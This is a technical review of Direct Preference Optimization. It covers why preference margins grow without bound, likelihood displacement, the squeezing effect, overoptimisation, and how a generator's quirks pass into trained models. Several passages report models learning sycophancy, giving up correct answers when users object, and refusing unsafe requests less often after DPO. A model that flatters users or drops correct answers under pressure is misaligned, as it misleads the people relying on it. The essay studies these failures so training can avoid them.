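Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the Bradley-Terry model can represent a preference that is certain only as an infinite difference in reward. That difference outweighs any finite penalty for leaving the reference model. A preference can also look certain in the data when it isn't, since three verdicts drawn from the population above would be unanimous 52% of the time.

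"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" (Azar et al.) tests DPO in a simulation with three possible answers and no language model. Each pair received one verdict: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. DPO moved all the probability to A at every penalty strength tried. It also drives the probability of an answer that never wins towards zero. Azar et al. expect such answers to be much more common in real data, since a small dataset contains some answers only once. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss that is lowest at a finite margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

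The reasoning of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also applies to growing datasets, though they do not discuss this case. Most preference datasets have one verdict per pair, so enlarging them means adding prompts, each with its own apparently certain verdict. The loss on each new pair also keeps falling as the margin between the two responses grows without limit. Ten verdicts on one pair would do more to fix this than ten new prompts, but only if the verdicts sometimes differ, so repeatedly querying a judge model that always returns the same verdict would not help.

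New prompts could help in one case, when the policy cannot tell two similar prompts apart. Conflicting preference labels on those prompts then act like repeated labels on a single pair, and the best margin becomes finite again. This fails when the policy is large enough to fit each label separately. Once every training margin is positive, widening all of them lowers the loss further, however many pairs there are.

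No real run reaches an infinite margin, because a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, offers a simple account of where training stops in practice. Suppose updates become negligible once the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin falls below some size $\tau$, which depends on noise, the learning-rate schedule and the length of the run. The margin at that point is

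$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

as long as $\beta$ is greater than $2\tau$. If a longer run halves $\tau$, the margin grows by roughly $0.69/\beta$, or about 7 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and the next halving adds about as much again. Progress gets slower and slower, but there is no ceiling.

The formula also complicates the usual advice to raise $\beta$ to keep the policy close to the reference model. Since $\beta$ multiplies the gradient, a very small value leaves the policy almost where it started. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and measured its distance from the reference model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. The divergence per token was 0.83 at a $\beta$ of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, but the policy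 hardly moved at 0.0005. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide the effect, but Kruzhilov also found it with AdamW when $\beta$ was very small.

Kruzhilov also found runs with almost identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. A normal-looking loss curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy has stayed near its starting point.

### How the chosen answer loses probability

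Neural networks share parameters between answers, so an update meant to change the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Training on a single pair can therefore fail to make the chosen answer more likely, whereas it would always do so if the model had a separate adjustable score for every answer.

Suppose a captioner sees a photograph of one dog on a lawn and gives the caption "one dog" a probability of 60%, "two dogs" 30% and "an empty lawn" 10%. It has one adjustable parameter, which it adds to a caption's score once for each dog mentioned. A preference pair marks "one dog" as chosen and "two dogs" as rejected, so training can widen the margin only by lowering the parameter. If the parameter drops by 2, the three scores change by −2, −4 and 0, and the probabilities become 43%, 3% and 54%. The margin has risen by 2 and the loss has fallen, but the most likely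 caption is now "an empty lawn", which is wrong.

Real models have many shared features, so each answer corresponds to a vector. Call the vector $w$ for the chosen answer and $l$ for the rejected one. If training adjusts only the model's internal state, a step changes the chosen answer's score in proportion to

$$\|w\|^2 - \langle w, l\rangle$$

In the dog example this is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the score falls. If the chosen and rejected answers shared no features, the second term would be zero and the score would rise. A pair is risky when the two answers are similar and the rejected one has more of the features they share.

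Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for this kind of failure, in which the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. They produced it with a single training prompt and one-token answers. After SFT on the preferred tokens, OLMo-1B answered "No" with a probability of 0.85. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced that probability to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

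A large fall in the probability of the chosen answer can also be harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were other ways of writing yes, such as the lower-case form. They saw similar displacement in models that had not gone through SFT, so displacement does not require prior training on the chosen answers.

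For full-length answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes before predicting each token. The score adds up these vectors for each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. This is the expression above with its sign reversed. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the outcome, so two answers can be worded differently and still have similar hidden states.

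In the clearest case of harm, from the same study, DPO on data meant only to teach models to refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. The researchers sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each unsafe prompt and used a judge model to mark refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, refusals increased.

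This connects displacement to a shared source only when one model writes both answers in a pair. Such answers are often similar, particularly when the model already behaves well. Razin and colleagues also ran DPO on answers written by a range of models and labelled by people, and found no displacement. But that comparison changed both the generators and the judge, so it does not isolate the effect of the generators.

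Adding more training pairs does not always help. Razin and colleagues prove that it can further lower the probability of a chosen answer, even when the new pairs express preferences unrelated to that answer. The drop is worse when pairs contradict each other, for instance when one prompt's chosen answer is another prompt's rejected one.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way good answers can lose probability, which comes from the softmax function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. Pushing down an answer with probability $p$ by a step of size $\eta$ lowers its score by $\eta(1-p)$. It also raises the score of every other answer $j$ by $\eta p_j$, so the most likely of those answers gains the most.

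The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ against caption D, first for a captioner that strongly favours one caption and then for one that spreads its probability more evenly.

| Caption | Peaked model, before | Peaked model, after | Flatter model, before | Flatter model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 40% | 42.8% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 30% | 29.1% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 29% | 27.8% |
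| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.3% |

In the peaked model, caption D loses less than one percentage point while A gains about ten, nearly all of it from B and C, which no judge rejected. In the flatter model, A gains less than three points. Ren and Sutherland call this shift in probability the squeezing effect and show that it gets stronger as the distribution becomes more peaked and as the rejected answer becomes less likely.

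The table includes only the push against the rejected answer. Where the chosen and rejected answers continue the same text, the push toward the chosen answer cancels the side effects on everything else. Once the two texts diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts, so the cancellation is incomplete. Ren and Sutherland leave the exact balance to later work.

Their experiments show the expected pattern. They ran SFT on the chosen answers from 5,000 pairs, then DPO on the same pairs, using several Pythia and Qwen models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers, rephrasings of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely. To find out where the probability had gone, they tracked the model's most likely token at each position. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through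 the data. They consider overconfidence in a few continuations the likely reason that some models produce repetitive text after long DPO runs.

Another experiment tested whether squeezing lowers answer quality. One version of the model went through SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, which made the rejected answers more probable at the start of DPO. Before DPO, ChatGPT chose this version's answers over the ordinary version's 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose them 69% of the time and Claude chose them 60% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that squeezing lowers quality, although the extra supervised data may have helped in other ways.

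Displacement and squeezing lead to different advice about where to get answers. Rejected answers from another model are often unlikely under the policy, which strengthens squeezing, so Ren and Sutherland recommend on-policy data. Yet the pairs that halved Llama's refusal rate were on-policy, and the drop came from the similarity between the two answers in each pair. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper for ICLR 2026, treats the two effects as one phenomenon and traces it to updates against rejected answers, which it finds grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. Even if this account is mathematically right, a developer choosing data still has to check for both unlikely rejected answers and pairs whose answers are nearly identical.

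Training against rejected answers may also help. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into its chosen and rejected halves and tracks the effect of each. The rejected half had no clear effect on answers to familiar kinds of prompt, but later in training it affected answers to unfamiliar kinds. The paper suggests that this half may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than SFT.

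The evidence for squeezing is less direct in vision-language models. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with ordinary DPO on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, averaging five runs of each. DPO scored 84.9 on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, no better than the untuned model and below SFT's 86.2. But DPO scored higher than SFT, 86.5 to 83.2, on a measure of how similar captions for Flickr30k photographs were to human captions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues attribute DPO's weaknesses to squeezing. They argue that a pair whose rejected answer is already unlikely can keep up to a fifth of the full gradient, enough to do damage. The benchmark scores are compatible with that explanation but cannot confirm it, because they do not measure which answers gained probability.

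### Quality rises, then falls

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how answer quality changes as the policy moves away from the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Each model learned from human preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, whose loss gives no gradient for a pair once $\beta m$ reaches 1. Three model sizes, three methods and seven values of $\beta$ gave 63 combinations. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

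Plotted against KL divergence, the win rate formed a hump for all three methods. At first, moving away from the reference model improved the summaries. Beyond some distance, it made them worse. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted the win rate with a formula from earlier work on reward models:

$$d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and method. For positive $b$, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. This equation had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The data therefore supports a curve that rises and then falls, but doesn't establish that this equation is the right one.

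The timing matters more for dataset size. Runs with small values of $\beta$, which gave the policy more room to move, mostly produced their best summaries about a quarter of the way through the first pass. After that, their win rates fell as the KL divergence rose. Repetition cannot explain the decline, because these models had not yet seen any pair twice and were getting worse from training on new pairs from the same dataset.

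The experiment did not vary the pairs and the number of updates separately, so it does not establish which was the cause. It also did not vary the SFT data, so it offers no direct evidence about the effect of a shared source.

The differences between methods allow a partial test of the argument about infinite margins. IPO overoptimised less than DPO and moved less far at the same $\beta$. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model it showed little or no decline. That supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. SLiC does not fit so neatly. Its loss is zero once $\beta m$ passes 1, so an infinite margin brings no benefit, yet it overoptimised about as much as DPO. With a small $\beta$ the target is still a large margin, which may be enough to cause harm. (At a $\beta$ of 0.01, it is 100.)

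*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's finite target limits how far the ratio between the two answers' probabilities can move, but not how far each probability can move. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well. In the dog example, the harmful policy has a margin of only 2.

The problem was worse in smaller models. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted further from the reference model and began to overoptimise almost at once, and its summaries were much worse than those of the two larger models. No model in the study exceeded 6.9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far this trend continues.

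The usual training statistics were little help in finding the peak. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the win rate and either the loss or how accurately the model ranked chosen answers above rejected ones. For IPO, they found a weak relation that disappeared when they compared models of the same size.

A fall in the probability of the chosen answers was not a simple warning sign either, because it can happen while the model improves. When the data share a source, this effect follows from the mathematics. Suppose SFT has fitted the chosen answers perfectly, so that the reference model writes accurate captions 90% of the time, the same rate as in the chosen captions. The average log-probability of those captions is −0.325. If DPO then makes the policy accurate 95% of the time, the average drops to −0.346, because the policy now gives less probability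 to the 10% of chosen captions that are inaccurate.

A model that matches a distribution exactly already gives samples from it the highest possible average log-probability, so any change to the model's distribution lowers that average. Rafailov and colleagues make this point about the common practice of running SFT on the chosen answers. When they plotted win rate against the fall in the chosen answers' log-probability, they found that win rate rose with a moderate fall and dropped with a larger one.

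Rafailov and colleagues explain that the loss does not hold the policy back because a finite set of pairs fixes only certain differences between log-probabilities, which leaves infinitely many policies with the same loss. If a dataset says once that A beats B and once that B beats A, the loss is lowest when the two answers stay in the same proportion as in the reference model. A policy can keep that proportion and still give almost all its probability to a third answer, C, that no judge has assessed. They reproduced this effect in a small recurrent network, where DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences outside the training pair.

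Later theory treats this as a problem of coverage, meaning how well the data represents the answers a policy might write. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves that a modified training method needs data covering only one good policy, rather than every policy that training might reach. The proof applies when each answer has its own adjustable probability. It rules out one source of overoptimisation but doesn't address the dog example, because that failure depends on shared parameters and could not occur in this setting.

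### Passes of SFT and passes of DPO

An earlier experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. After one pass of DPO, the policy ranked every training pair correctly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. Yet their best model came from one pass of SFT followed by three of DPO.

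| Training after one pass of SFT | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| One pass of SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| One pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| Three passes of DPO (the final model) | 7.34 | 90.6 |

Both tests use GPT-4 as the judge, and this AlpacaEval predates the version that corrects for length. On AlpacaEval, the improvement from one pass of DPO to three is larger than the reported uncertainty of about one point.

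Perfect training accuracy is the condition under which DPO's loss has no finite minimum, so the theory predicts that the margins would keep growing, but not how fast. Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a low learning rate, and a well-separated pair has little weight at that $\beta$. Zephyr was also slightly larger than the biggest Pythia model, which degraded least in the summarisation study. Its training may have ended before its performance peaked.

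When Tunstall and colleagues gave Zephyr more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse. The number of SFT passes therefore affected how long DPO could run before it did harm, and a developer who tunes the two stages separately could miss this. The SFT checkpoint with the best supervised scores is not necessarily the best starting point for DPO.

Squeezing is a plausible mechanism. Ren and Sutherland trained models with SFT on the chosen answers for zero, one or ten passes, then ran DPO with the same learning rate. More SFT made the predictions more peaked, and the probabilities of almost all the tracked answers then fell faster during DPO. In the table of captions, more SFT corresponds to starting from the peaked model instead of the flatter one.

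But in that experiment they measured probabilities without measuring the quality of the answers, and Tunstall and colleagues did the reverse. The extra supervised training may also have done harm itself, as a second pass of SFT did in the table above, although that pass used different data.

The role of a shared source is even less certain. Ren and Sutherland used the same prompts and chosen answers in both stages. Tunstall and colleagues used two separate datasets and did not report how many prompts they had in common, so their regression may have needed no overlap. Repeating any narrow set of answers could make a model's predictions more peaked. Neither team tested whether overlap matters beyond repetition, which would take runs with the same number of SFT passes, some on the preference data's own prompts and answers and others on unrelated ones.

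## Why does more data from one generator not average out its quirks?

A larger preference dataset averages out random errors. If a judge sometimes picks the worse of two answers at random, those mistakes favour no particular trait and largely cancel over many pairs. A generator's quirks don't cancel, because the model repeats them from one prompt to the next. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any difference in their quirks helps to predict which answer was chosen, so the policy can learn those quirks instead of what makes an answer better.

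### How well a habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues derived how much a single habit gives away. Take any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as bold text, and guess that the answer with the trait is the chosen one. If both answers have it or neither does, toss a coin. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's answers with the trait and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

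$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the trait is more common in the rejected answers, the guess should go the other way, so the general result is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%. In 56 of every 100 pairs, only the chosen answer has bold text, and in 6 only the rejected answer does. In the other 38, both or neither have it. Guessing that the answer with bold text is the chosen one, and flipping a coin for those 38 pairs, is right 75% of the time.

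The formula does not depend on the number of pairs. The measured accuracy would usually fall within a point or two of 75% in a sample of 1,000 pairs and within a tenth of a point in a sample of a million, so more data only makes the clue more dependable.

The formula holds even if the two models' outputs aren't independent. The accuracy exceeds one half by half the difference between the 56% and the 6%, and that difference always equals $p_c - p_r$, even if some prompts lead both models to use bold text. The same difference determined the average push of the first DPO step in the caption example, where the policy's own habits dropped out of the calculation.

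Real generators differ in many ways at once, and combining these differences makes a generator easier to identify. If three unrelated habits were each as lopsided as the use of bold text, a guess based on all three would name the right generator about 90% of the time.

Overall averages can also hide a clue. Suppose the chosen model uses bold text in 80% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its coding answers, while the rejected model does the reverse. With equal numbers of both prompts, each model uses bold text 55% of the time, so the trait looks harmless. But because the policy's output depends on the prompt, it can learn one rule for mathematics and the opposite rule for code, and each is right 75% of the time. Curci and colleagues prove that the same formula holds within any such group of prompts.

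### Does DPO use the clue?

A clue can be present in the data without the policy learning it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed this for a simplified policy that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Some features measure quality, and others merely accompany it in the training data. While margins are small, the weights with the lowest DPO loss satisfy

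$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference model, $\mu$ is the average difference between chosen and rejected answers on each feature, and $\Sigma$ contains the average products of those differences. Both averages depend on the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from that source gives better estimates of them but does not change their true values.

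When the differences in two features are unrelated, the equation gives each feature a weight proportional to its average difference divided by the variance of that difference. In the bold text example, suppose the chosen answer is more accurate than the rejected one in 60% of pairs, less accurate in 20% and equally accurate in the rest. The average difference is 0.5 for bold text, with a variance of 0.37, and 0.4 for accuracy, with a variance of 0.64, so bold text gets about twice the weight of accuracy. The weighting favors consistency over importance, and a model's formatting is usually more consistent than its advantage in accuracy.

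The extra weight does no harm as long as the trait and the quality stay correlated. Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance on new data into a part that shrinks as pairs accumulate and a part that depends on how much the correlation has changed. The second part remains however large the dataset is. For a policy that writes its own answers, training itself is likely to break the correlation, since adding bold text is easier than getting more facts right.

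Their experiments used artificial data, in which they could control the correlation. They trained a small neural network on pairs where irrelevant features correlated with quality, then tested it on pairs where the correlation was reversed. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as they added training pairs, but rose to about 70% when a quarter of the training pairs had answers of equal quality, different irrelevant features and random labels. The plateau therefore came from the kind of data rather than the amount. In another experiment, a language model that chose between invented hotels was right 92% of the time on familiar data, 74% when details such as the size of the lobby no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed.

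### What a pool of generators changes

Curci and colleagues also considered datasets in which the generators vary from pair to pair. The gap in the formula then becomes an average over all the pairings. Suppose a dataset mixes three pairings in equal shares. The chosen model uses bold text 50 percentage points more often than the rejected model in the first pairing, 30 points less often in the second, and 10 points more often in the third. The average gap is 10 points, so the guess is right only 55% of the time.

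The clue disappears completely if the judge chooses on quality alone and the trait is unrelated to quality across the models in the pool. Neither assumption quite holds in practice, because judges tend to favour long or heavily formatted answers and stronger models may write longer ones. Curci and colleagues accept that pooling cannot remove a trait that good models share.

Each kind of prompt also needs a mix of generators. If one pair of models writes all the mathematics answers and another pair writes all the code, the dataset has four generators but is effectively two single-pair datasets. Adding a fifth model helps only if its quirks offset those of the others.

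### One pair against many

Curci and colleagues compared judged answers from many models with answers from single pairs of models, using the prompts from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, an Allen Institute model. They tested five model pairs, each from one model family, and every run took 1,000 steps with 128 answer pairs per step. The table gives the change in OLMo2-1B-SFT's average over four benchmarks and the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers.

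| Source of the answers (chosen / rejected) | Chosen answer longer (% of pairs) | Median extra length (characters) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55 | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 81 | 524 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-0.6B | 82 | 510 | +0.46 |
| OLMo2-32B / OLMo2-1B | 44 | −8 | −0.44 |
| Gemma2-27B / Gemma2-9B | 87 | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo2-7B / OLMo2-1B | 48 | 0 | −0.88 |

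The five single pairs average −0.14. The judged set helped most on IFEval, which tests instruction following (+7.79 points against −0.31), and on grade-school mathematics (+6.29 against +0.50). It also beat the smaller Qwen pair for all six other models that Curci and colleagues trained, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Three of those models scored lower after training on the Qwen answers than before.

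The table doesn't support answer length as the explanation. The two Qwen pairs have large length gaps and did best among the single pairs, while the OLMo pairs have almost no gap and did badly. This may be partly because the training loss divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which weakens the reward for long answers.

Curci and colleagues then looked for subtler clues in answers to grade-school mathematics problems. They recorded 11 formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and a box around the final answer, and trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The classifier's inputs did not include whether an answer was correct. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for a pair of OLMo models with almost no length gap and 100% for another pair, which they picked as an extreme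 case.

Formatting was therefore enough to identify the chosen answers, at least in mathematics. But Curci and colleagues did not run the classifier on the judged set, so how much the two kinds of data differ is unknown. They also did not remove the formatting clues and retrain to test whether the clues caused the poor scores. They considered this impractical because the relevant clues vary with the kind of prompt.

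The comparison with the judged set has a larger problem, because the two sets differ in more than their number of generators. A judge compared the actual answers in the judged set, whereas the single-pair data always labels the larger model's answer as better, and some of those labels must be wrong. The gap between +4.80 and −0.14 therefore combines the effects of variety, ranking method and the choice of models. Single-pair data also doesn't always do worse. When Geng and colleagues trained the larger Tülu model, data from one pair of Qwen models matched judged data.

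The runs also used different learning rates. At the rates that suited the judged set, the single-pair data often caused severe damage, so Curci and colleagues searched down to $10^{-8}$ for those runs to make the comparison fairer. The need for lower rates is also a small piece of evidence that the single-pair data pushes the policy in the same few directions, because such pushes accumulate and move the policy further at a given learning rate.

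### Mixing generators without a judge

A better test of variety doesn't use a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and, for each prompt, drew the chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one. They also tried a smaller mixture of seven models from the single-pair experiments. The table shows the change in average score across seven benchmarks.

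| Model trained | Single pairs, average | Seven generators | Nine generators | Judged set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine-generator pool beat the average single pair for three of the four models. At best, it closed about two-fifths of the gap to the judged set, which suggests the judge or the choice of generators accounts for most of the original difference.

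Nearly all of this improvement comes from IFEval, where the pool added between 2 and 9 points. On the other six benchmarks, the pool beat the single pairs for only two of the four models, by about 0.4 points on average, and did worse for the other two. IFEval was also one of the three tests that Curci and colleagues used to sort the generators. No test questions leaked, but sorting by that test probably gave the pairs a clearer difference in following instructions, which would help whether or not variety did. This objection applies less to the seven-generator mixture because it reuses the earlier models, but its gains over single pairs were at most 0.4 points. The formula itself is secure, but how much it matters in practice is less certain, and these results are compatible with a modest effect.

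### When the chosen generator also wrote the SFT data

The formula covers the two sides of the preference data but not SFT, so connecting it with a shared source requires knowing whether SFT passes on a generator's habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* by training classifiers to recognise which model had written a text. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers from each of five commercial chatbots identified the writer of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

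A classifier could tell apart two copies of a Qwen base model with 98.9% accuracy after one was trained on answers from a Llama model and the other on answers from a Gemma model. When a Llama base model and a Gemma base model were instead trained on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above chance. After SFT, a model writes much more like the generator of its training data than like it did before.

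The habits also extend beyond formatting. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer, the classifier still identified which of the five chatbots had written it 88.9% of the time. When another model paraphrased the answers, the classifier's accuracy was 91.4%. Stripping bold text and bullet points from a preference dataset would therefore leave most of the clues in place.

Together, these results suggest what happens when one generator writes both the SFT answers and the chosen answers. Suppose that generator uses bold text 80% of the time and another model, which uses it 30% of the time, writes the rejected answers. SFT has already brought the policy to 80%. More SFT would leave it there, since imitation has nothing left to correct. DPO would not, because bold text still wins in 56 pairs out of 100 and loses in 6. If the policy can adjust only how often it uses bold text, the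 DPO loss is lowest when the odds of bold text have grown by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{56}{6}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a $\beta$ of 1, that factor is 9.3. A policy that began with bold text in 30% of its answers, like the rejected model, would end at 80%, exactly the chosen generator's rate. A policy that began at 80% would end at 97%. At the more common $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimum is bold text in practically every answer from either starting point. A real run would stop well short of that, but the policy that began at 80% would move further above the chosen generator's rate throughout the run.

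This is an inference, because none of the studies above compared preference data from the SFT generator with equivalent data from a different generator. The heading experiment by Geng and colleagues comes close. Their Llama model already used more headings than the chosen answers did, and DPO still made it use far more.

The inference also depends on which model generates the rejected answers. If the policy generates them after SFT, their style is roughly the same as that of the chosen answers, so the gap is close to zero and bold text doesn't predict which answer was chosen. The same is true when one model generates both answers and a judge chooses between them, unless the judge favors bold text. Sun and colleagues found that classifiers could barely distinguish one model's answers under different sampling settings, with at most 59.6% accuracy where chance is 50%. Accuracy was higher for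 different sizes of Qwen2.5, between 63.1% and 85.5%. Using two models from one family, as Curci and colleagues did, therefore reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

### A trait that no single pair shows

Some traits spread from generators to the policy even though nobody can find them in the answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often models drop a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as asking whether the model was sure. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% of the time after DPO.

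About half of Olmo 3's preference data consists of 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. Blank and colleagues ran DPO on random subsets of these pairs.

| Single-generator pairs used for DPO | Rate of giving in (%) |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 14.3 |
| 20,000 | 17.9 |
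| 50,000 | 27.3 |
| 75,000 | 31.1 |
| 100,000 | 33.0 |
| 125,000 (all) | 38.1 |

Over the same range, accuracy on MMLU, the knowledge test that supplied the questions, rose only from 56.3% to 57.7%. A developer who watched only that score would see a near plateau while the extra pairs were still changing the model for the worse. Each run made one pass over its data, so larger sets also meant more updates, and the experiment does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates.

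This is the closest thing to a direct observation of the overshoot in the bold-text example. The policy started at almost the same rate as the chosen generator, 12.5% against 13.6%, and finished nearly three times higher. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's answers became the chosen ones, lowered the rate to 0.6%. (It also reduced MMLU accuracy to 39.3%, partly because many answers became too long for the test to process.) Across 15 pairings of models from three families, the log ratio of the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

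The preference data contains almost nothing that resembles the behaviour. Only 4% of Olmo 3's pairs come from conversations with more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and the model wrongly gave way in none of them. A judge model found that the chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, it was the rejected answer about nine times in ten.

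Blank and colleagues also tried to filter the trait out. They used a measure of the model's internal activity to find the pairs most closely linked to the behaviour, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. This fits with generators being recognisable, since a model trained to prefer everything that distinguishes one Qwen model from another may also pick up traits that none of the training prompts call for. Their conclusion also means that a developer can't rely on inspecting pairs one by one.

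The contrast between the chosen and rejected answers seems to matter more than the chosen answers alone. Six other preference methods raised the rate at least as much as ordinary DPO did on Olmo 3's full preference data, while SFT on the chosen answers from those data raised it only to 21.3%. Olmo 3's other large set of pairs, for which GPT-4.1 ranked answers from 23 models, also had a smaller effect, with a rate of 21.1%. When Blank and colleagues averaged the generators' own rates, this result lay on the same trend line as the single pairs, so the mix of generators may explain it without a special role for GPT-4.1 as judge.

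The size of the effect depends on how the user objects. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, the Olmo model already gave in 97.5% of the time before any preference training, so DPO could hardly make it worse. All the policies in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### When more generators make a model less safe

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn against using a wider variety of generators to avoid the risks of a single pair in safety training. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first by SFT on two public datasets, one of them a safety dataset, and then by DPO on 10,000 prompts from the safety dataset. They kept the prompts the same and varied the sources of the answers. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests and measured how often it complied in two ways. GPT-4o rated the answers for harm, and a keyword check counted every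 answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance. The table averages their results over the six models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Harmful according to GPT-4o (%) | No refusal phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original dataset | Policy's own | 57 | 86 |
| Larger model's | Policy's own | 55 | 85 |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 54 | 77 |
| Best of six models' | Worst of six models' | 28 | 63 |
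| Original human-labelled pairs | Original human-labelled pairs | 26 | 74 |
| Best of 11 models' | Worst of 11 models' | 22 | 36 |
| Policy's best | Policy's worst | 14 | 54 |

The formula suggests grouping the data by how well an answer's source predicts its label. Wang and colleagues instead group the first three rows with the two pools as "multi-model" data, and conclude that a model learns safety best from its own answers. In the first three rows, the source always predicts the label, and those rows have the worst results by both measures. In the pools, a reward model picked the best and worst answers, so the source predicts the label much less reliably. When the policy writes both answers, the source doesn't predict the label.

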